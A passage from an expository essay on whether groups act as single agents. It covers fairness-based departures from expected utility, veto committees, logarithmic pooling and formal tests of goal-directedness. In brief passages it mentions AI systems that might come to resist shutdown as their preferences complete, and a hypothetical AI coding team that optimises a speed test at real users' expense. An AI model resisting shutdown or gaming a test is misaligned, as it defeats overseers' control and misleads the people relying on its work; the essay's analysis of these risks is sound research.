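Scott Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames Kulveit discusses, rejects independence because it prevents a group from caring about fairness. His example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will be offered an important job in California, in which case they will certainly go there. The numbers below are invented to fit the story:

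| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's utility | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Garrabrant's groups maximise the geometric mean of their members' expected utilities. For two members with equal weight, this ranks options by the product of their expected utilities. If the only options are Atlanta and Boston, the couple choose Boston, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Before they hear about the job, they must decide where to go if there is no offer. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, so the product is 11. With Boston, they expect 2 and 5.2, so the product is 10.4. They therefore plan on Atlanta, since the chance of California already favours Bob.

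This breaks the independence axiom, because adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference. A weighted sum can't produce that reversal, since California would add the same amount to both sides. Garrabrant's rule also allows a group to prefer a coin toss. If Alice and Bob have one cake they can't cut, tossing for it scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving it to either of them outright scores 1 × 0 = 0.

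The usual objection is that someone could exploit such a couple. After the job falls through, they must choose between Atlanta and Boston, so a trader might expect them to pay to switch to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they will refuse, because they think Alice is owed Atlanta for accepting a plan that would probably have favoured Bob.

The outcome then depends on whether they keep to the plan. If they know that they will reconsider after bad news and choose Boston, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback is not available to them, and they must settle for the one that scored lower. If they keep to it, they must pass up the city they would choose if starting afresh. *On The Independence Axiom* describes independence as the axiom that expected utility theory mostly depends on, and the other three as relatively uncontroversial. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition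 of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom and names Allais and Ellsberg preferences as the standard objection to it.

In a common version of the Allais case, people choose a guaranteed million over an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they choose a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires the same choice both times. In Ellsberg's cases, people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Individuals with these preferences are still agents in the ordinary sense, so it would be odd to deny that a couple is one agent only because it breaks the same axiom.

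Another way to keep the axiom is to count "Atlanta after the job fell through" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes, which the couple's utility function could then value differently. Critics have also suggested that the couple should move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant's example assumes that no efficient compensation is possible, which is more plausible for a choice of home than for a choice of restaurant.

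### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examines what happens when they don't. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

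If the robot always divides the cake equally, each expects 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights cannot offer them this. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth 30w, giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − w), and dividing it is worth 20. Dividing is best when w is between one-third and two-thirds. Outside that range, the same person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If w is exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot can use the colour to break the tie, but one of them still expects no more than 20.

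Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy must multiply each member's starting weight by the probability that member gave to what the group has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1. Alice's share of the total is then 0.9, which is above two-thirds, so she gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, her share would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would still have divided the cake. Dividing it is better in that case because each of them expects 20 from an even split and only 18 from a bet.

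*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, derived the same rule. When the members have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula. Both papers assume that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Another difficulty is that a member who loses a large bet may no longer want to keep the agreement.

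The robot follows one policy throughout, although someone who watched only the divisions could easily conclude that two agents were taking turns controlling it. Mathematically, it acts like a single agent that is unsure whether it is in the world as Alice sees it, where her utility counts, or the world as Bob sees it, where his does. Economists treat a shift in bargaining power within a family as evidence against a single family utility function. In this case, the shift is part of a plan that Alice and Bob both wanted, and its size follows from their earlier beliefs.

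### Committees with vetoes

A group can also violate completeness. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that committees whose members can all veto a change are a natural alternative to utility maximisers. The example he later used with his colleague David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* has the two of them sharing a pizza, which they replace with another only if both agree:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
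|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to mushroom or pepperoni. The committee keeps what it has in these cases, but not because it is indifferent. If it were indifferent, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other. But both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no single utility function fits the committee's preferences.

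Still, nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a cycle of trades and charging a fee for each one. The full cycle would leave the committee with its original pizza and less money. Both members would consider that worse, so at least one of them would have vetoed a trade along the way.

Wentworth showed that such a committee, if it has enough members, can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. He also applied the idea to financial markets. The traders in a market never agree to give their wealth away, and what the market will buy or sell depends on how that wealth is distributed. Two markets with the same prices can therefore behave differently because of their histories.

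Wentworth later changed his mind after Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the members could do better by signing a contract. John could promise not to veto changes from mushroom to anchovy if David promises not to veto changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni in every hundred pizzas. John loses 1 on each of the first ten and gains 2 on each of the second ten, while David gains 2 on each of the first ten and loses 1 on each of the second. Each comes out ahead by 10, and the net effect is that pepperoni replaces ten mushroom pizzas. The contract may need to apply only with certain probabilities so that the two kinds of change balance.

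Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with gaps of this kind in its preferences has a reason to fill them and will keep doing so until it maximises a utility function. They connect this to Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that wouldn't resist being shut down. A system with a reason to complete its preferences might not keep that property.

They present the argument as informal and list several problems with it. John and David must hold the same beliefs about which pizzas they will be offered, or they may not agree on the probabilities. The two also have to think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. A real committee might fail to agree on terms or have no way to enforce them. Incomplete preferences can also come from ignorance or limited time to think, in which case there may be no members to sign a contract.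 The argument is strongest for groups whose members can easily make reliable promises.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member gains by joining a group. They describe an agent by the probabilities with which it brings about different outcomes, and treat the logarithm of each probability as the utility the agent gives that outcome. The group's probabilities come from a *logarithmic pool*:

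P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, the weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so the pool resembles Harsanyi's formula. But the group spreads its choices over several outcomes instead of always picking the best one, as a utility maximiser would. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

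With only two possible outcomes, two members whose probabilities differ can't both benefit from pooling. Suppose Alice and Bob choose between soup and salad for their shared lunch each day. Alice picks soup 60% of the time and Bob 90%. With equal weights, the pool picks soup about 79% of the time. Alice gains because her favourite becomes more likely, and Bob loses because his becomes less likely. The pooled probability always lies between the members' own, so when they share a favourite, the one who favours it more strongly must lose. If they have opposite favourites, both lose.

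A third outcome makes mutual benefit possible. Suppose each of them usually wants soup but also has a dish that the other rarely chooses:

| | Soup | Alice's dish | Bob's dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Bob | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Group | 93.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Alice's expected utility alone is 0.89 × ln 0.89 + 0.10 × ln 0.10 + 0.01 × ln 0.01, or about −0.38. Under the group's probabilities it rises to about −0.34, and Bob's rises by the same amount. Each gives up most of their own dish for more soup, which both like best. If they took the plain average of their probabilities instead, soup would stay at 89% and both would be worse off than alone. Taking a plain average is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting that member decide. Lee and colleagues prove that it can never help one member without hurting another, whatever the weights.

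Lee and colleagues' definition of benefit has an odd consequence, however. Alice could have raised her expected utility to −0.12 without Bob, by having soup every day. Her gain from pooling therefore shows that the group concentrates on what she already favoured, not that she needed a partner, and this may be compatibility more than cooperation. The theory does rule out some groups, since Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of agents no choice of positive weights benefits everyone.

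Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of different components that pool to produce it. A group can therefore gain from joining a larger one while some of its parts lose. Many neural networks add up scores for each possible output before turning them into probabilities, which makes the pool a natural model of them. But they caution that the components in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable part of a network.

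### What would count against unity?

An observer who requires one fixed utility function would classify the couple with the Atlanta plan, the owners of the cake robot and the pizza committee as aggregates. This requirement seems too strict for groups whose members have good reasons to stay together and whose joint behaviour responds sensibly to changes. It may also wrongly exclude new groups, if Wentworth and Lorell are right that members need time to work out contracts.

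But the requirement is useful because a group can fail it. Without it, an observer can explain almost any behaviour by adding detail. If the couple's choice of city depends on a failed job offer, the observer can count the offer as part of the outcome. If a group refuses two trades that seem to conflict, the observer can add another member with a veto. Since Lee and colleagues can divide nearly any agent into components, finding a division that fits is no evidence that the components exist.

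A reasonable compromise is to allow a departure from Harsanyi's formula only when the observer has beforehand stated the rule behind it. For example, a group that claims to follow a fair plan should keep to it after bad news. A veto committee should never accept a change that makes one of its members worse off, unless the members have agreed on a contract. If the rule is that weights shift with evidence, they should shift towards the members who predicted that evidence.

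Suppose the coding team's speed agent thinks there is an 80% chance that a supplier will release an update by Friday, and the accessibility agent thinks there is a 20% chance. The update affects neither agent's goal. Before Friday, the team accepts a delay of up to 10 milliseconds for each accessibility problem it fixes. If the update arrives, a team that settles bets efficiently should give the speed agent four times as much weight relative to the accessibility agent as before, and so accept a delay of only 2.5 milliseconds. If the limit stays at 10 milliseconds, the team may have fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's formula. If it rises to 40, neither fixed weights nor the betting rule can explain the change, and the observer has some evidence that the two agents are still competing for control.

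## Does treating the group as one goal-seeker predict its behaviour?

An observer who states a group's goal in advance can measure how well that goal predicts the group's behaviour. Computer scientists first developed such measurements for single agents, usually simulated creatures in a small grid world. Their methods all build on the intentional stance. Some compare the goal's predictions with those of a mechanical rule, some compare them with chance, and others examine how the system reacts when its actions start to have different effects.

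### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* does what best serves a goal, apart from occasional mistakes. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A go-playing neural network may only react to the board position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

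The observer doesn't know beforehand which rule or which goal to try, so the method averages over all the candidates. Let D be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over possible device rules, and let G be their probability averaged over possible goals. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation assumed that the triangle followed rules based only on what was in front of it and its last move, while the agent explanation assumed that its goal was one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device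 explanation. The agent explanation was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the triangle was assumed to have a single fixed goal, the detour looked like a long series of mistakes, and the device explanation fitted better. The agent explanation became the better fit once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally. An observer would need to make the same allowance for a company that changes strategy mid-year, though a model that permits many changes can fit almost any behaviour.

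The method can also favour an explanation that predicts poorly. After 100 random moves, it gave the device explanation a probability of 0.92, although guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have predicted the moves better than either explanation. The result shows only that one explanation predicted better than the other. To use the method on an ant colony or a team of AI agents, an observer would need to add a third explanation, in which every member pursues its own goal.

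### Changing what actions do

Sometimes we cannot tell from a record of behaviour whether a result came from a goal or from luck. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue against the comparison of agents with devices. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock does not fit this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

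The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose.

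Both changes affect how the world works over many trials. Kenton and colleagues represent them with *mechanism nodes*. Each variable in the model, such as the mouse's choice or its position, has a mechanism node for the rule that produces it. Pushing the mouse left once changes a variable, but permanently altering the ice changes a mechanism. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's decision rule changes.

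More experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop reacting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by trial and error, where the training process adapts but the finished program does not. Similarly, an insect colony may be unable to adjust to a change that natural selection would adjust to over many generations, so an observer has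 to specify whether the test is of the colony or of natural selection.

The method has trouble with groups whose members want the same thing. In one example, a person and a robot both act for the person's benefit, but only the person knows what that is. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. The algorithm's output also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, the mouse would seem to want a particular position for its own sake.

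### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They calculate how much better the pursuit of a utility function U predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a system that makes a series of decisions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(dₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here dₜ is the system's action at step t, sₜ is the situation it faces, and k is the number of actions available. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

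The term π_β(dₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action dₜ given sₜ if the system were pursuing U with competence β. MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so the prediction assumes only the goal and how well the system achieves it. For a single decision, this makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × expected utility). With β = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large β the system almost always takes the best action.

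Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts the right direction with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that chose at random would score 0. Evidence adds up over repeated choices, so after 50 of them, a model based on the goal would typically give the 80% mouse's choices about 15,000 times the probability that random choice would. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the model fits its behaviour perfectly with a negative β, so the observer also needs to check the sign of β.

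Success at an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is pursuing that goal. In a grid world with a cliff, the best possible policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square and 18.9 when it was any of four squares. When a neural network searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed above 30 throughout, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described it better than the official one. Similarly, a company's profits during a boom would be weak evidence that it was aiming at profit, but its choice of customers might fit a more specific goal very well.

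The score describes behaviour only under the conditions in which the observer measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early choice that leads them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* could help to separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the observed behaviour.

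### The constant-utility problem

Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. An observer can also write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else, which makes the system look as if it pursued a goal perfectly. Every system would count as an agent under a test that allowed either function.

A constant utility does badly in any test of prediction. In the balloon experiments, it would make all four moves equally likely, so a goal or rule that predicted better would soon beat it. Its MEG score is exactly zero for the same reason. In the intervention test, a system with a constant utility has no reason to change its behaviour when its actions have new effects, and Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't change their behaviour without a reason.

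Excluding a utility function tailored to the behaviour takes more care. Orseau and colleagues tried only four goals, and the general version of their method gives goals with longer descriptions a lower prior probability. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every predictable system perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does, so they define goals over outcomes, such as getting the cheese, rather than actions. For the same reason, scoring a language model on whether it aimed to write the text it wrote would be uninformative. An observer of a team of AI coders should likewise state the team's goal as a property of the finished program, not as a list of the edits the team made.

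### A group as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues extend these ideas from single agents to groups. They use *causal games*, diagrams of players' decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Each decision and event also has a mechanism node. For a decision, this node represents the player's strategy, which may depend on another player's strategy.

A player is an agent with a given utility function if it *responds rationally* to that function. This means that, whatever the other mechanisms are, it adopts a strategy that a rational player with that utility could choose. The observer has to define "rational". The usual standard is *best response*, which requires the strategy to give the highest expected utility while everything else stays fixed.

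To be a *non-trivial* agent, the player must also act differently on the same observations in at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the rock but doesn't fully solve the constant-utility problem. A player that changed its strategy erratically would still count as a non-trivial agent, because every strategy is a best response when utility is constant.

A group is one agent if a model that contains a single agent is a valid *causal abstraction* of a model that contains the members. The observer needs two translations between the models. One, written τ, turns detailed events into simpler ones, such as three votes into a committee's decision. The other, ω, turns changes to the members into changes to the single agent. For example, persuading two members to care more about cost might become a rise in the committee's concern about cost. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention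 y that ω can translate,

P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y))

where V stands for the variables in the detailed model, V* for those in the simple one, and P and P* for the probabilities each model gives. In other words, changing the members and then summarising the result must give the same answer as applying the translated change to the single agent. If either model has several stable results, the two must have the same ones. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible change to the simple model must also correspond to some change in the detailed one.

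A group can fail this test even when its members have the same utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who each choose 0 or 1. Each player gets one point if both choose 0, two points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate players can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by changing alone. The model with two separate players has two stable results and the one-agent model has only one, so the pair is not one agent.

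If each player expects the other to adjust to its choice, both choose 1 and the one-agent model becomes valid. A real group might get stuck in a similar way. For example, a team of coders might all keep an old software library, even though they would all prefer a newer one, because any coder who switched alone would break the program.

### The actor and the critic

In *actor-critic* learning, a common way of training AI systems, the actor and critic together aim at the reward, though neither does so alone. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses an action. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for its chosen action, so it picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the prediction for the chosen action. This is highest when the prediction is accurate, whether the reward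 is high or low.

Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and action B does so with probability 0.9. The good state brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the bad state does so with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for A and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for B, so the actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to A. If the experimenter swaps the effects but freezes the critic, the actor keeps choosing B, which now brings less reward.

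Kenton and colleagues report that this case led the AI researcher Paul Christiano to question the use of causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. A reasonable-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent implied that the system was not trying to influence either the state or the reward, although in practice it influences both. Kenton and colleagues traced the mistake to leaving out the actor as an agent, and suggested that a simpler diagram with a single reward-maximising agent would also be accurate.

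Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this simpler diagram is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. Whatever the four probabilities are, an actor with an accurate critic takes an action that a single agent maximising reward could take. Someone who examined the two separately would find an actor that follows advice and a critic that makes predictions, but would miss the goal of the whole system.

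The proof relies on the critic being right about both actions. The critic's utility does not guarantee this, because misjudging an action that the actor never takes does not lower that utility. Suppose the critic wrongly predicted 0.1 for B in the original example. The actor would choose A, the prediction of 0.38 for A would be correct, and neither part would have a reason to change. The pair would be stuck with the worse action, much like the two players at 0 and 0.

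### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group whose members never adapt cannot be a non-trivial agent. The result holds for strong abstractions, and only if the simple model keeps every distinction in what the group observes.

A building has a thermostat in each of its 50 rooms, and each thermostat is wired to turn on that room's heater when the temperature is below 20 degrees. The simple model treats the building as one decision-maker that observes all 50 temperatures. Because the abstraction is strong, any change in that model corresponds to some real change, such as colder weather or weaker heaters. None of these changes alters the wiring, so the building always switches on the same heaters at the same 50 temperatures and has no adaptive strategy.

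The argument fails if the simple model includes only the average temperature. An average of 20 degrees could mean 20 degrees everywhere, or 15 in half the rooms and 25 in the rest. If a new wind began to chill one side of the building, the heaters there would come on at an average temperature at which all the heaters had previously stayed off. The building would seem to have changed its strategy, even though each thermostat still followed the same rule.

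It is less clear how the theorem applies to AI agents built on language models. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, but they can read about a change and act differently. Their strategies count as fixed if the news is treated as an ordinary observation, but as adaptive if it is treated as a change of mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues make a related criticism of *Discovering Agents*. They show that its algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when the model includes mechanism nodes, but not when the same causal structure is drawn without them.

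### Five countries vote on pollution

Most groups will match a one-agent model only approximately. To measure how closely a group might match, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first term is the benefit of pollution, and the others make further pollution at home and worldwide increasingly costly. The researchers then lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated where the votes would settle.

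The one-agent model gives each country a utility function of the same form, A × q − B × q² − D × Q². A country that maximises this while the others' pollution stays fixed will choose

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

The researchers estimated D/B for each country from how it reacted when only the other countries' citizens changed, except under the random dictator rule, described below, where they used the average of the citizens' own values of d/b. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences affect A/B, and tested it on 500 more.

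They compared three voting rules:

- In *VCG voting*, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, citizens report their utility functions and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Payments make it best for each citizen to report honestly.
- In *median voting*, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels.
- In *random dictator voting*, the country picks a citizen at random and follows that person's utility function.

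Suppose a country has three citizens who differ only in a and prefer pollution levels of 2, 3 and 10. If we ignore the other countries, VCG voting picks the average, 5, and median voting picks 3. A random dictator would pick 2, 3 or 10 with equal probability. If a campaign persuades the third citizen to prefer 7, the VCG result falls to 4 but the median stays at 3.

The errors below are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the result from before the intervention. For the random dictator, that result is an average over many draws.

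| Voting rule | Baseline's error | One-agent model's error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The one-agent model is exactly right for VCG voting, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form. The small error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its low error is the more interesting result.

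But the low errors are weaker evidence of national goals than they look. Once D/B is fixed, any set of five pollution levels is the best response for some values of A/B (2q + 2(D/B)Q for each country), so the utility family can't rule out any single result. The model can predict wrongly only if the network fails to predict A/B from what happened to the citizens, so the score partly measures how predictable the votes are. A harder test would force one country to pollute more and check whether the others cut back by the amounts their estimated D/B implies.

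Larger or different interventions might well have produced larger errors. The researchers lowered a by at most 0.1, from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65, and used the same range for training and testing. They didn't change how much citizens minded the harm. They also assumed that the interventions didn't change D/B, which they knew to be true only for VCG voting.

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that the interventions have no effect. A more informative comparison would train the same network to predict pollution directly from the changes in citizens' preferences, without giving the countries any goals. If that network did equally well, the national utility functions would not have improved the predictions, at least within the tested range.

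Much of the model's error under the random dictator rule came from the random draw, because the model had no information about which citizens the countries had picked. The draw also explains why the baseline's error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules. On any one occasion, each country follows a single person's utility function exactly, and a country with a permanent dictator would fit the one-agent model perfectly. The poor score shows that no single goal lasts from one draw to the next.

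### Is goal-directedness an objective property?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Abel and colleagues take a similar view of agency in general.

Some of the examples are situations in which behaviour cannot reveal a goal. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random. If it contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is equally good. The MEG score is zero when a system cannot affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This seems a minor problem. MacDermott and colleagues treat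 the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence may not mean a lack of goals, and a tester can repeat the test with cheese in the maze.

Identifying the exact goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat now or save the cheese for later. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering other food or delaying the meal. But someone can always describe a finer distinction that the experiments haven't covered.

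The most important objection for groups concerns agents that influence each other. Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese and can watch each other. If one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that single-agent models leave this out, and that game-theoretic methods quickly require too much calculation. Jørgensen and colleagues answer the first half of the objection, since their models allow strategies to depend on one another, but the amount of calculation is still a problem. Even with their very simple citizens, they had to approximate the results of median voting by repeatedly updating each country's response.

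Looking inside a system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. These programs did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can encode the same goal in too many ways. But raw weights may be a poor place to look. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined the internal states of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid world, and found structured states consistent with the model pursuing a goal. The model's behaviour varied with task difficulty and was mostly unaffected by irrelevant changes to the grid, though irrelevant objects that looked like goals did distract it.

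Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to run AI systems in realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first defining the goals. They concede that a simulation may not match how people will use the systems later. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and don't apply them too widely.

This leaves less disagreement than the title of their paper suggests. Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's prior beliefs. An observer chooses the goal, the variables, the interventions and the rival explanation, but the system's behaviour determines whether the prediction comes true. Two observers who make the same choices should get similar scores.

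Suppose the team of AI coders has made a web shop's checkout page faster. Its goal might be a fast page, or only a good result on the developers' speed test. Both goals predict the same behaviour until a tester offers the team a change that improves the test result but slows the page for real customers. Accepting the change would be evidence that the team's goal isn't a fast page. But if each coder was told only to improve the test result, those instructions would explain the choice without assuming that the team has a goal of its own.

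## Does the whole carry information that its members lack?

Unlike scoring a group against a goal, methods from information theory don't require anyone to propose a goal first. An observer records what each member does over time, then calculates how well the records predict what happens next, both separately and together. If the records together predict something that no single record predicts, the group has a structure that a list of its members would miss. It is less clear whether that structure has anything to do with a goal.

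### Counting bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain we are about something, in bits:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. *Mutual information* measures how much one thing tells us about another:

I(S; R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R)

where H(S, R) is the entropy of the two together.

Ann and Ben each flip a fair coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins differ, a rule called *exclusive-or*. Someone who sees only Ann's coin still has a 50% chance of guessing whether the lamp is on, so her coin carries 0 bits of information about the lamp. The same is true of Ben's coin. Someone who sees both coins knows whether the lamp is on, so together the coins carry all of the lamp's 1 bit of entropy. That bit is *synergy*, information that the parts give only jointly.

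If Ben instead copies Ann's coin and the lamp lights up on heads, each coin carries the whole bit and the second adds nothing, so the information is *redundant*. If the lamp lights up when Ann's coin lands heads and Ben flips his independently, the bit is *unique* to Ann's coin.

Most real cases are mixtures. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend splitting the total into four parts:

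I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

An observer can measure how much information each part carries about Y alone and how much both carry together, but these measurements give only three equations for four unknowns. Solving them requires a definition of redundancy, and a common choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

The amount of synergy depends on which definition is used. If the lamp lights up only when both coins show heads, the two coins together carry 0.81 bits of information about it, and each coin alone carries 0.31. The common definition therefore counts 0.31 bits as redundant and 0.5 as synergy. Another definition gives 0.31 bits of synergy, because it counts only what someone could reveal about the lamp without revealing anything about either coin. Riedl and Rosas say that no definition suits every case, because some of the properties researchers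 want are incompatible. The full calculation is also impractical with six or more members, so researchers usually examine groups of two or three.

### Where does an individual end?

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use mutual information to find individuals without assuming that they have membranes or reproduce. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to pick out living things they had never seen. They propose that an individual carries information from its own past into its future.

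Let Sₙ be the present state of a candidate individual, Eₙ the state of its environment and Sₙ₊₁ the candidate's next state. What the present tells us about that next state splits into two parts:

I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

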